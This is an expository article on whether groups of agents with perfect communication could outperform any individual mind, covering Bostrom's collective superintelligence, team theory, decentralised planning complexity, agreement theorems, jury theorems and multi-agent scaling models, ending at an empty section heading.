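# Collective superintelligence: whether many agents with perfect communication could outperform any individual intelligence

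## What is meant by a collective superintelligence

In chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller minds that together do far better than "any current cognitive system" over a wide range of general fields. None of the minds is superhuman alone. This is the usual definition, and the EA Forum's wiki entry *Collective superintelligence* still uses Bostrom's wording.

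Bostrom described two other kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's example is a human brain copied into software and run at ten thousand times its normal speed, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and vastly smarter, in roughly the way people are smarter than elephants or chimpanzees. It is hard to picture because we have no example of one. Any of the three kinds could eventually invent the others, so Bostrom credited them all with the same reach in the long run, though their direct abilities differ.

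Bostrom argued that collectives do best on problems that people can divide into parts, work on in parallel and check part by part. More workers can then finish more parts per day, and one bad part does not spoil the others. Building a space shuttle and running a chain of hamburger restaurants are problems of this kind. Collectives do worse when every part depends on the others and no step can be verified separately. Bostrom doubted, for example, that a large group of hired writers could produce the equal of *In Search of Lost Time*, which Proust wrote alone. He suspected that some scientific breakthroughs, some strategy and perhaps much of philosophy are also like this, and that no number of ordinary humans could solve such problems without first making themselves smarter.

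For Bostrom, a collective superintelligence has to outperform everything that existed in the early twenty-first century, including organisations, by a wide margin in many fields. He thought companies and states fall short of this standard, even though a company like SpaceX designs better rockets than any one engineer could. A 50% rise in world population or a better format for academic conferences would not be enough either. "MegaEarth", an imaginary planet with our technology and a million times our population, would qualify. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once.

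In the comments on *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on the chapter, one reader disputed the MegaEarth arithmetic. The reader pointed out that Europe had under 200 million people in 1700 and still had Newton, while today's far larger supply of trained composers has not produced a thousand Mozarts. The same reader had counted significant advances per scientist and found a fall of three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The reader blamed organisation, arguing that science produces more than scientists can notice. Others replied that earlier scientists had taken the easy discoveries, and a physicist described doing this with graphene, where each publishable experiment was much harder than the last. Neither side had evidence that could separate the two explanations. If the organisational one is even partly right, a bigger population without better communication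 would help less than Bostrom's example suggests.

Sources also disagree about whether companies count as superintelligent. The economist Glen Weyl, quoted in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), holds that superintelligence is "already all around us" in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, because these do things no human can do alone. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* says that companies are, but only in a limited sense. A commenter on AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* applies a demanding test, different from Bostrom's, and concludes that they are not. The commenter argues that outsiders can often see that a company is making a mistake, and that its share price jumps when it finally sacks the chief executive, whereas a strong chess program makes no mistakes that an ordinary player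 could recognise.

The most explicit recent attempt to set a threshold for superintelligence is Google DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). It requires a system to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and to do so perhaps ten times faster. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues add that one such superintelligence might itself consist of millions of running instances.

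### What the group has to beat

Weyl and Bostrom disagree about which minds a group should be compared with, but hardly at all about what companies can do. "Outperform any individual" can mean that the group beats any of its own members, any mind that now exists, or any possible mind with the same total resources as the group.

Suppose ten friends enter a quiz of 100 questions. Each knows 40 of the answers, and together they know 80. Because they share everything, they score 80, more than any member would alone. They still lose to an existing individual, the national champion, who plays alone and knows 90. Now imagine one person with all ten friends' memories. That person would also score at least 80, so the team could at best tie with a mind that had equal resources. Recruiting more friends might help the team beat the champion, but it could still at best tie with the imagined person, who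 would gain the new friends' memories too.

The any-member reading is the usual one in research on collective intelligence. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Superminds Test*, write it as a formula:

g(f₁, …, fₙ, I) > max fᵢ(x)

Here fᵢ(x) is what member i produces alone on problem x, and g is what the group produces when its members interact according to some structure I. The group shows collective intelligence if its result beats the best solo result. The structure matters because, as Li and colleagues note, n agents that never read one another's output amount to n separate agents, however good each one is.

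Groups pass this test fairly often. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Warren and colleagues, 2025) attributes their advantage to having more senses, memory, processing and ways to act. If each pigeon's guess about the way home has an independent error with variance σ², the average of n guesses has variance σ²/n, so a hundred pigeons cut the typical error to a tenth. A pigeon can therefore benefit from joining a flock, but we need the equal-resources reading to judge whether a flock is a good way to organise a hundred pigeons' worth of eyes and brain.

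On that reading, a single mind sped up in proportion to a group's size should do at least as well as the group at anything the group can do. *Superintelligence 5* argues that the group needs a task that can be divided, has to send messages between the parts, and cannot finish any one part as quickly as the fast mind could. Ten people looking for a fact on the internet find it only a bit sooner than one person, while one person running at ten times the speed finds it ten times sooner. The one counterexample given is that groups contain people with different knowledge and approaches, and the notes partly answer it by adding that a single fast system could try different approaches at different times.

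It may be impossible to build an individual mind with the same resources as a collective. A hundred computers are not equivalent to one computer that is a hundred times faster, and many important algorithms have steps that must run one after another. A collective could therefore perform worse in theory than every individual mind with the same resources and still be the best system anyone can build from the hardware they have. The reading that compares a collective with existing minds, which is the closest to Bostrom's definition, may matter more in practice.

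### The parts of perfect communication

Perfect communication is an idealisation in which every member immediately receives all the information that every other member has, understands it and believes it, and sharing it uses no resources. A group can meet some of these conditions while falling far short of the others.

Bandwidth is how much a member can send in a given time. People have little of it, since speech carries far less than goes on in the speaker's head. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher whom Genewein and colleagues discuss, thinks this limit helped humans by forcing them to form abstractions and model one another, which machines with more bandwidth may not need to do. Delay is how long a message takes to arrive. It is now close to zero for people, but it would be noticeable to much faster minds. Bostrom estimates that to a mind running a million times faster than ours,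 a light-speed message across the globe would seem to take about as long as a flight does to us. Loss is whatever goes missing or gets garbled on the way. It trades off against bandwidth because, as Pilgrim and colleagues point out, denser signals are more prone to error.

Engineers can improve all of that with better equipment, but shared meaning is harder to achieve. According to the entry on collective intelligence in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, diverse views, which are much of the reason for having a group, also make it harder for members to understand each other. Trust is another problem. In the quiz, the one friend who knows the answer has to convince nine who do not, and in less friendly groups, members have their own interests and reasons to slant what they report.

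Even with perfect communication, an agent is still limited by its capacity to process what it receives. Suppose an office worker returns from two weeks away to 2,000 emails, all from trusted colleagues, written in plain language and delivered intact within seconds. Reading them at a minute each takes 33 hours, and until then the worker does not know everything they contain.

Science has the same problem on a larger scale. The reader who objected to MegaEarth observed that a field's attention is limited because each researcher can read only so many papers a year. Suppose each of N researchers reads 100 papers a year and writes one. For everyone to read everything, the field would need N × N readings a year, but it has only 100 × N. Each person can therefore read a tenth of the new papers in a field of 1,000 researchers, and a hundredth in a field of 10,000. The reading required grows with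 the square of the number of researchers, while the reading they can do grows only in proportion to it, so free and instant access to every paper does not close the gap.

Perfect communication has to cover intentions as well as facts, because members who know the same facts still have to settle who does what. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) studies many AI agents that send jobs to shared computing services, and finds that making each agent well informed does not make the population efficient. The agents must notice that capacity has changed, act on the change and spread themselves out. Agents given the same input respond with the same probabilities, which does little to help with this last step.

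Taken literally, perfect communication makes reading effortless, which means every member must be able to hold the whole group's knowledge. Such a collective may no longer be a group. Bostrom expected a collective that kept tightening its links to eventually become a single large mind, and there is a proof that pooling makes a group equivalent to one agent.

### Why AI revived the idea

Among humans, most of these conditions are stuck roughly where they are. AI systems can change several of them at once.

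A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by predicting repeatedly. It reads and writes in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words, and the number of tokens it processes is a convenient measure of how much computation it has used. An agent is a system that observes, reasons and acts towards a goal. In current AI practice, this means a language model using tools in a loop. It observes the situation, chooses a step, runs a search or a piece of code, reads the result and repeats the process.

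Richard Ngo's *AGIs as collectives* (2020) argues for thinking in terms of groups of artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AIs with broad abilities comparable to a person's. The argument is mostly economic. Whoever trains one AGI will have strong reasons to make many copies, which can do more useful work, and to let them communicate if that work produces knowledge. Ngo calls the result a collective AGI. Its members are each generally intelligent and fairly similar, perhaps identical at the start, unlike the specialised modules inside a single AI. Ngo compares a collective AGI to humanity as seen by chimpanzees, for whom the threat came from millions of humans with a shared culture rather than from one clever human.

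Several parts of perfect communication get easier in such a group. Members can send each other data at whatever rate their builders allow. Genewein and colleagues add that a digital system can be copied without loss, memories included, and that instances with the same design can share the raw adjustments they make while learning, a little like passing on a skill without teaching it. However, they note that watching a recording of someone else's decisions is not always enough to learn how to decide. Copies with a common goal would also have less reason to distrust one another. But every token an agent reads from a colleague uses computation that could have gone to the problem.

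The σ²/n rule for the pigeons holds only if their errors are independent, so it usually won't apply to copies of one model, which tend to make the same mistakes. The copies' shared design helps them understand each other, but it also means they have less to tell each other.

Ngo argued that doubling the size of one person's brain would add far more intelligence than bringing in a second person, because the parts of one brain have been shaped to fit each other. Ngo saw flexibility as the collective's advantage, since people find it much easier to change how they coordinate than how their brains work. A commenter objected that this may not carry over to AI, as nobody has shown that an AI's internals are hard to modify. The same commenter doubted that there is a sharp line between one AI and many, and suggested cutting all the cables between two halves of a system as a test. If both halves kept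 pursuing goals, the system had contained at least two agents.

To test whether a team of agents is worth having, researchers need a single-agent baseline, which is the score one agent gets on the same task working alone. The choice of baseline determines which reading the experiment bears on. If five agents use 20,000 tokens each and the lone agent also gets 20,000, a win for the team shows that it beat one member, but it may have won because it used five times as many tokens. If the lone agent gets 100,000 tokens, the comparison is budget-matched and comes closer to testing the equal-resources reading. It still doesn't fully test that reading, because a better-designed single agent might have used the same 100,000 tokens more effectively.

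## Theory: what perfect communication gives a group

Experiments can only approximate the equal-resources comparison, but mathematicians can settle it for idealised groups. Their work began in economics with team theory, which Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner developed and set out in a 1972 book. Radner (2018), in *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics*, defines a team as a number of decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information. Because they share the same interests, nobody has a reason to lie or withhold information. If a team does badly, its members either lacked information or had poor rules for acting on it.

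Groves and Radner (1972), in *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, calculated what communication is worth to one kind of team. A resource manager knows how much of a raw material there is, and n factory managers each know the conditions in their own factory. They all want to maximize total output. If nobody communicates, the resource manager can do no better than give every factory the same amount. With one exchange, the resource manager announces a price that reveals the total supply, and each factory manager replies with how much they would want at that price. With complete communication, everyone learns the total supply and the conditions in every factory.

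Complete communication beats the single exchange by an amount that stays below a fixed limit however many factories there are, while the gain from the single exchange grows at least in proportion to the number of factories. So in a big team, sending one number in each direction achieves nearly everything that perfect communication could. The proof assumes that output is a simple quadratic function of the decisions and that conditions vary independently from factory to factory. It also helps that the managers know in advance which number to send.

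### Acting together without talking

The factory managers decide once. Most groups act, see what happens and act again. The standard model of this is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, which Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman defined in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013), a paper first presented in 2000. It has these parts:

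- S, the possible states of the world
- Aᵢ, the actions open to agent i
- P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₘ), the probability that the world moves from state s to s′ when the m agents take those actions
- Ωᵢ, the things agent i might observe
- O(o₁, …, oₘ | a₁, …, aₘ, s′), the probability that the agents then observe o₁, …, oₘ
- R(s, a₁, …, aₘ), the reward, a single number for the whole team
- T, the number of steps

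Each agent follows a policy, a rule for what to do after any sequence of its own observations. Planning means choosing all the policies together to maximize the expected total reward.

Suppose two repair robots look after four pumps arranged in a square. One pump is faulty, and each is equally likely to be the faulty one. The first robot's sensor detects whether the faulty pump is in the front or back row, and the second robot's sensor detects whether it is on the left or right. Each sensor is right 90% of the time, independently of the other. Opening a pump takes both robots, and they have time to open only one.

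If the robots cannot talk, their best plan is to pick two diagonally opposite pumps in advance, say front-left and back-right. The first robot goes to front-left if it detects "front" and to back-right if it detects "back". The second goes to front-left on "left" and to back-right on "right". They succeed only if the fault is in one of those two pumps (50%) and both sensors are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 81%), so their chance is 40.5%. A single robot strong enough to open a pump by itself would have a 45% chance, because it would find the right row 90% of the time and then guess between two pumps. If the two weaker robots tell each other their readings, they can both go to the pump where the row and column meet, and their chance rises to 81%.

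Finding the best plan is also much harder when agents cannot talk. Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the problem's description. For problems in the class P, the time grows at a manageable, polynomial rate. For those in PSPACE, the memory grows at a polynomial rate, but the time may grow exponentially. For those in NEXP, even checking a proposed solution can take exponential time. Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning for two or more agents in a Dec-POMDP is among the hardest problems in NEXP, as long as there are fewer steps than states. The same problem for one agent is only among the hardest in PSPACE. The team's problem therefore provably has no fast general solution method, and its worst cases probably take doubly exponential time.

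Their proof uses a puzzle about tiling an enormous floor, with rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. Each agent sees one randomly chosen square and names a tile for it, and the pair loses if the two tiles break a rule. Neither agent knows which square the other has seen, so they can be sure of never losing only if they have agreed beforehand on a valid tiling of the whole floor. If they could tell each other their squares, they would only need to choose two tiles that follow the rules.

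A planner can always rewrite the team's problem as one for a single imaginary agent that chooses a whole rulebook for each member rather than individual actions, but the new problem is exponentially larger. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), no efficient rewriting exists unless PSPACE and NEXP are equal, which few computer scientists expect.

### How sharing turns the group into one agent

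*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) added messages to this kind of model. At each step, every agent observes something, sends a message, reads the others' messages and then acts. Messages arrive instantly and without errors, and agents remember everything. They all know the model and know that the others know it. Under free communication, sending a message never reduces the team's reward.

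Pynadath and Tambe first proved that agents in such a team should tell each other everything they observe. A team that shares everything can do at least as well as one with any other communication policy, such as withholding some readings or lying about them, because each member can work out from the full record what it would have believed under that policy and act on it.

Once all the members share everything, they have the same history of observations. Pynadath and Tambe describe a single agent that observes everything the members observe and takes combined actions, each made up of one action per member. The states, probabilities and rewards are the same as in the team's problem. The team can follow any plan for this agent, because each member can look up the combined action and carry out its own part. The team then does exactly what the single agent would do and earns the same reward.

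The robot example shows why sharing readings makes planning easier. Without sharing, each robot needs a rule that assigns one of four pumps to each of two readings. Each robot therefore has 4² = 16 possible rules, which makes 256 pairs of rules. The planner has to judge each pair as a whole because the value of one robot's rule depends on the other's. With sharing, there are four possible pairs of readings and 16 pairs of destinations, which makes 16⁴ = 65,536 possible plans. But the planner can treat each pair of readings as a separate problem and pick the best of 16 options for it, so it has to check 64 options in total.

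Pynadath and Tambe worked out how hard planning is for different kinds of teams. Each entry below names a complexity class, and the team's planning problem is among the hardest in that class. The only class not yet introduced is NP, which contains problems whose solutions are quick to check but may be slow to find.

| What the agents observe | No communication | Communication at a cost | Free communication |
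|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the full state | P | P | P |
| Their observations together reveal the state | NEXP | NEXP | P |
| Even their combined observations leave doubt | NEXP | NEXP | PSPACE |
| Nobody observes anything | NP | NP | NP |

Communication makes no difference in the top and bottom rows, where the agents have nothing to tell each other. In the middle rows, it helps a lot if sending messages carries no penalty. If there is a penalty, the worst cases are as hard as if the agents could not communicate at all. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) likewise found in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* that adding communication left the worst-case difficulty unchanged for every class of problem they studied.

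Much of the difficulty is in deciding what is worth saying. Tambe had earlier built a system called STEAM, which has a simple rule for when an agent should tell its teammates that a job is finished. The agent sends the message if the probability that the others would otherwise carry on, multiplied by the penalty for their doing so, exceeds the penalty for sending it. If there is a 10% chance that they will waste an hour, the message is worth sending if it takes less than six minutes. Pynadath and Tambe showed that STEAM sends too many messages in a wide range of settings. They also derived an exact test for whether to send this one message, but it can require an agent to consider on the order of (|S| × |Ω|)ᵀ possibilities, where |Ω| is the number of combinations of observations. For the pump robots over ten steps, that is (4 × 4)¹⁰, or about a trillion, so deciding whether to send the message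 could easily take more effort than sending it.

### How the ideal collective would operate

A team with perfect communication never faces that decision. At every step its members observe, share what they observed, combine it into one joint belief, assign actions, act, and use the results to start again. The joint belief is a probability for each possible state, and every member has the same one. If b is the old belief, a the combined action and o the combined observation, the new belief is

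b′(s′) ∝ O(o | a, s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts which state the world is likely to be in after the action. The first factor then gives more weight to states that make the new observations likely. The ∝ sign means the results still need to be scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the robots now have time for more than one attempt, and their first readings are "front" and "left". After sharing them, both robots give front-left a probability of 81%, front-right and back-left 9% each, and back-right 1%. They open the front-left pump and find nothing wrong with it. Front-right and back-left rise to 47% each, and back-right to 5%. Their new readings are "front" and "right", which raise front-right to about 98%, so they go there next.

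This collective needs no leader, because every member can work out the same assignment from the same belief. The members still need a common rule for breaking ties. After the first failed attempt, front-right and back-left were equally likely. If two robots had each picked one at random, they would have ended up at different pumps half the time. On other tasks, the agents have to act differently from one another. The AI agents that all responded alike to news of spare capacity had the same information but no plan that gave them different actions. In the Dec-POMDP, the plan assigns an action to each agent by name, so identical agents with identical beliefs can do different things.

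The formal model assumes that someone has already computed the best plan. That may be a large assumption, since PSPACE problems can still take exponential time.

### Why no group can beat the best possible individual

The single agent in Pynadath and Tambe's proof suggests a limit on groups of every kind, including those that communicate badly. Take any group, and imagine one agent with all its members' sensors and limbs, all their memories and as much computation as they have between them. This agent could imitate the group. It would run each member's thinking separately, pass on only the messages that the members would have sent, and carry out the actions they would have chosen. It would then do exactly as well as the group. It would also be free to drop the imitation whenever it found something better to do. So

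best result of any individual with the group's resources ≥ best result of the group

In the formal model, a team with perfect communication and a single individual are equal, because the team can follow any plan that the individual could. Without perfect communication, the individual can do much better. A single agent that controlled both pump robots and read both sensors would have an 81% chance of success, twice that of the robots that cannot talk.

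On the equal-resources reading, then, every group can at best tie, like the quiz team. The argument doesn't limit a group under the other two readings. It also doesn't guarantee that a group will reach its own ceiling, which depends on how much its members' mistakes overlap and how many steps must happen in order.

The weak point of the argument is the phrase "equal resources". To keep up with 100 people, one mind would have to think 100 times as fast as a person, and perhaps nobody can build such a mind. It could instead have 100 processors working in parallel, but then it would internally look much like a group with excellent communication. If defenders of the argument count such a system as an individual, the claim that no group beats the best individual becomes easier to defend but less interesting, because the best individual may itself be a group.

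Physical delay causes a similar problem that better engineering cannot remove. Suppose two machines 10,000 kilometres apart must each respond to local events within 10 milliseconds. Two controllers, one beside each machine, can do this, but a mind in one place cannot, because at least one machine will be 5,000 or more kilometres away, and light takes about 33 milliseconds to travel that far and back. The mind could keep a fast reflex at each site, but those reflexes would have to act without waiting for signals from each other, as members of a group do.

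Pynadath and Tambe's proof avoids this difficulty by assuming that messages arrive instantly. Where delay matters, a group can outperform every mind located in one place. The imitation argument then applies only to a mind with parts in all the same places as the group's members. The group still cannot outperform that mind, because each part could copy the member in the same place.

A large mind can imitate many small ones, but small minds can imitate a large one only if they can split its thinking into steps that each of them can handle.

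### What a message costs

Perfect communication lets agents exchange as many bits (zeros and ones) as they like. Communication complexity, a field Andrew Yao founded in 1979, measures how many they need to exchange. Two people, traditionally called Alice and Bob, each have a string of n bits and want to answer a question that depends on both strings. Bob can always send his whole string, which takes n bits, so the interesting problem is how few bits are enough.

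Suppose Alice and Bob each have a file of a billion bits and want to know whether the files are identical. To be certain, they may have to exchange about a billion bits, whatever method they use. If they accept a tiny risk of error, Alice needs to send only 40 bits. They agree beforehand on 40 random selections of positions in the file. For each selection, Alice tells Bob whether her file has an odd or even number of ones in those positions. If the files differ anywhere, each selection has a 50% chance of revealing it, so the chance that all 40 fail is 1 in 2⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion.

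Other questions can't be answered with so little communication. If Alice and Bob want to know how many bits differ between their n-bit files, to within roughly the square root of n, they must exchange a number of bits proportional to n, even if they use randomness and accept some risk of error. A group can therefore do some tasks with little communication, but for others it has to come close to sharing everything.

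### How much talk agreement takes

Agents can agree on an estimate with far less communication than they would need to share everything they know. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved a theorem about Bayesian agents, which start with a probability for every possible state of the world (their prior) and update it by the rules of probability as they learn more. If two honest Bayesians have the same prior, and each knows the other's current estimate of some probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end, then their estimates must be equal. This holds even if they have seen different evidence and neither knows what the other has seen. In 1982, as *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) recounts, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that two such agents can reach agreement by announcing their estimates in turn, and that this takes a finite number of rounds if the world has finitely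 many possible states.

A finite number can still be enormous. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, began with the conjecture that this was why honest, rational people fail to agree: the conversation would take too long. It turned out to be wrong. For two agents to agree to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, they need at most

1/(δε²)

messages. If it is enough that they come within 25 percentage points of each other with probability 75%, then ε and δ are both 1/4 and the limit is 64 messages. The amount that each agent knows does not appear in the formula. Two agents with a library of evidence each need no more messages than two with a page each.

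To see why, suppose Alice and Bob still have a substantial chance of disagreeing by more than ε. Each message then moves the listener's estimate by a substantial amount on average. Aaronson showed that the average square of the estimates therefore rises by more than δε² with every message. The estimates lie between 0 and 1, so their squares cannot exceed 1, and the rises must stop after at most 1/(δε²) messages. Messages of two bits each are enough, though the proven limit on their number is then several thousand times higher. For N agents, the number of messages grows in proportion to Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of links a message must cross to get from one agent to another.

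Bayesian agents with the same prior trust each other much more than people do. In one of Aaronson's examples, Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%. A person in Alice's position might hope to move Bob to 10% or 15%. If Alice and Bob are such agents, she should expect him to move, on average, to 90%.

A group that stops talking once its members agree may also miss an answer they could have found by combining what they know. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) gives an example in which Alice and Bob each receive a private bit and want to know whether their bits differ. Both also see the result of a coin flip. The bits match 90% of the time after heads and differ 90% of the time after tails. Alice and Bob therefore both put the probability that their bits differ at 10% after heads and 90% after tails,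 so they agree before either has sent a message. If they had told each other their bits, they would have known the answer for certain.

*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) studies agents that keep telling each other which action they expect to be best until they agree. Reaching agreement this way can take arbitrarily many bits, even when a better-designed conversation would have been short.

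Aaronson's bound depends heavily on the common prior. He came to think this assumption is the real flaw in Aumann's picture of disagreement, since nothing in physics or biology would give two people the same prior. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, dropped the assumption and found an upper bound for two agents on the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²) messages, where D is the number of possible states. If a state consists of 30 yes-or-no facts, D is about a billion. Copies of one AI model might come closer to a common prior than people do, because they start out identical. Even a common prior may not be enough, because, as *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015) points out, Aumann's proof also needs the agents to have common knowledge that they share it and that they all update on it in the same way.

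### Knowing the facts without knowing what follows

Aumann's agents also instantly work out everything that follows from what they know. If a state of the world consists of 10,000 bits, a Bayesian needs a probability for each of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ states, which no physical mind could store in a list. Aaronson designed a procedure that lets agents with limited computing power imitate the ideal conversation so well that nobody could tell the difference from their messages. The computation it requires does not depend on how much the agents know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). For the loose agreement that took 64 messages, 1/(δ³ε⁶) is 262,144, which makes the computation infeasible. Aaronson accepted that the procedure was impractical.

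Later results rely on weaker assumptions about the agents. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* replaces perfect Bayesian reasoning with forms of calibration, which roughly require that things an agent predicts with 70% confidence happen about 70% of the time. Ordinary algorithms can meet this standard and still reach agreement. *Collaborative Prediction* (2025) builds on this and gives conditions under which such agents also successfully combine their information.

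Agents with limited computing power can share every fact they have and still disagree, because they can disagree about things that no observation would settle. Robin Hanson, whom Aaronson cites, called such agents "Bayesian wannabes". He proved that, under certain assumptions, two wannabes who knowingly disagree about the world must also disagree about something that does not depend on the state of the world, such as the result of a calculation.

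The formal theory therefore leaves out the results of reasoning, which are among the main things that members of a group have to tell each other. Suppose everyone in a group knows the number 8,633 and wants its prime factors. The message "89 times 97" would be worthless to an ideal Bayesian, since it follows from what everyone already knows. With a number hundreds of digits long, the same kind of message could save the others years of work. Members of a real group who divide up the search and report what they find can gain a great deal from messages that contain no new information in the theory's sense.

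## Theory: how far extra members can help

If communication takes no time or effort, an extra member need not make a group perform worse, because the others can ignore whatever the newcomer sends. How much the newcomer helps depends on what the group is doing. Its members may be judging the same question, making separate attempts at the same problem, or working on different parts of one job, and the gains from adding members diminish at a different rate in each case.

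### Cancelling errors

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out how often a jury reaches the right verdict by majority vote. Suppose an odd number n of people answer a yes-or-no question. Each is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, added up over every k greater than n/2

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k people are right. If p is 60%, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101. If p is below 50%, extra voters do harm. A majority of 101 people who are each right 40% of the time is right only 2% of the time.

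When some members are better than others, they should have more say. Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush proved in 1982 that if errors are independent and both answers are equally likely beforehand, the best rule gives each member's vote a weight of

log(p / (1 − p))

Suppose a group has one expert who is right 90% of the time and four other members who are right 60% of the time. The expert's weight is 2.2 and the others have 0.41 each, so the group should follow the expert even when all four others disagree. A simple majority vote would be right 79% of the time, less often than the expert alone. With ten ordinary members instead of four, the best rule lets them overrule the expert when at least eight of them disagree with the expert. This raises the group's accuracy only from 90% to 90.6%.

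A team that shares all its evidence can do at least as well as one that shares only votes, so the jury theorem gives a minimum for what a group with perfect communication can achieve.

### Shared mistakes

A group can only cancel errors that differ. Suppose each pigeon's guess about the way home has variance σ², and the errors of any two pigeons have correlation r. The variance of the average of n guesses consists of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, all divided by n²:

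(nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²) / n² = σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With independent errors, a flock of size m would have variance σ²/m. The real flock is therefore worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent pigeons. This is its effective team size. If r is 0.2, perhaps because a magnetic storm pushes all the pigeons the same way, then ten pigeons are worth 3.6 independent ones and a hundred are worth 4.8. No flock is ever worth more than 1/r, which is 5. A hundred such pigeons cut the typical error to 46% instead of a tenth.

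Better communication doesn't raise this limit. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (Liu, Kong and Pei, 2026) derives the same formula for AI agents that send their estimates to a central one, with an added term for errors in the messages. As the number of agents grows, that term shrinks to nothing, but the shared error stays. A different kind of member does help. One newcomer whose errors are independent of the flock's would raise the effective size of the hundred pigeons from 4.8 to 5.8, more than any number of additional pigeons from the same flock could.

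The outcome of a vote also depends on which questions the members get wrong together. Suppose half the questions in a quiz are ordinary ones that each voter gets right 90% of the time, and half are trick questions that each voter gets right 40% of the time. Each voter is right 65% of the time overall. A majority of 101 voters will get nearly all the ordinary questions right and nearly all the trick questions wrong, for a total of 51%. The group would do better to let one randomly chosen member answer everything, and adding more voters would lower its score further.

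### Many weak agents or one strong one

A vote among 101 agents takes 101 times as much computation as one agent's answer. Liu and colleagues used a mathematical model to find when a team does better than a single agent given the same amount of computation. They considered yes-or-no questions and measured an agent by its bias, which is twice its accuracy minus one. An agent that guesses has a bias of 0, one that is right 60% of the time has a bias of 0.2, and a perfect one has a bias of 1.

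The model depends mainly on three numbers:

- β is how quickly a single agent improves. Ten times the budget multiplies its bias by 10ᵝ, as long as the bias is small.
- γ is the share of a vote's bias that survives being sent. It is 1 for perfect messages and 0.6 if one vote in five arrives reversed.
- ρ is the chance that the agents in a voting group all give the same answer, right or wrong, instead of voting independently.

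An agent can only read so much text at once, so a large team has to vote in stages. The agents form groups of b, each group takes a majority vote, the results go into new groups of b, and so on up to a single answer. While the bias is small, each stage multiplies it by about

α = γ(ρ + (1 − ρ)g), where g = b × C(b − 1, (b − 1)/2) / 2ᵇ⁻¹

Here g is the value that a vote among b independent agents would achieve, which is 1.5 for groups of three and about 1.9 for groups of five.

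If α is 1 or less, the bias shrinks at every stage, and a tree with many stages ends up no better than a coin toss. If α is above 1, the bias grows until it reaches a ceiling. Liu and colleagues call this change a phase transition, after sudden changes such as water freezing. For groups of five with γ at 0.6, the transition happens when ρ is about 0.24. Liu and colleagues simulated such trees 50,000 times, starting with agents that were right 52.5% of the time, and the results closely matched the formula. The simulated agents obeyed the model's assumptions, so the simulations check the mathematics but don't show how well the model describes real agents.

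Perfect messages remove the danger of collapse. If γ is 1, then α is above 1 for any ρ below 1, and a deep enough tree approaches 100% accuracy. This is too optimistic for copies of one AI model, because the voting model assumes that each voting group has its own shared mistakes, which later stages can outvote. No stage would correct a blind spot that every agent has. The voting model also leaves out trick questions. In the quiz above, any two voters' results have a correlation of 0.27. With ρ set to 0.27, the formula gives a single vote among 101 such voters an accuracy of 90%, but the true figure is 51%.

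To compare the team with one strong agent, Liu and colleagues calculate how fast each improves. N agents have about Nˢ times the bias of one, where

s = log α / log b

A single agent with N times the budget has Nᵝ times its original bias, so the team improves faster if s is greater than β. Suppose 25 independent agents, each right 51% of the time, vote in groups of five with perfect messages. Then s is 0.39, and the team is right 53.5% of the time. One agent with the whole budget would do worse than the team if β is 0.2 (51.9%) and better if β is 0.5 (55%). Liu and colleagues proved that s can never exceed 1/2 for groups of any size, so a team that votes this way can't improve faster than a single agent whose β is 1/2 or more.

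The best number of agents depends on how much of the budget each one must spend on messages. If s is 0.4 and β is 0.2, each agent should spend half its share on messages, and the team overtakes the single agent once the total budget is more than four times what one agent spends on messages. If messages use none of the budget, the formula implies that dividing it among more and smaller agents always helps. That must stop being true at some point, because an agent with a budget of three tokens can't reason.

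A bigger problem with using the model to argue that teams beat individuals is that one agent could answer the question 25 times and take the majority of its own answers. If those answers are as independent as the team's, it would be right 54% of the time, slightly more than the team's 53.5%, because counting all 25 votes together loses less information than counting them in fives. Liu and colleagues list repeated answers among the ways a single agent can use its budget, and they prove that a central agent that can read every message does at least as well as any hierarchy. An agent that takes the majority of its own answers has a β close to 1/2, so no tree can improve faster. In the model, the team outperforms only single agents that can't make good use of a large budget. Such agents may be common, but the result does not contradict the argument that an ideal individual with equal resources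 can always imitate the group.

Liu and colleagues compare their predictions with a study of 180 arrangements of agents, described in Google Research's *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*. The study found that adding agents often stopped helping or made results worse.

### More attempts

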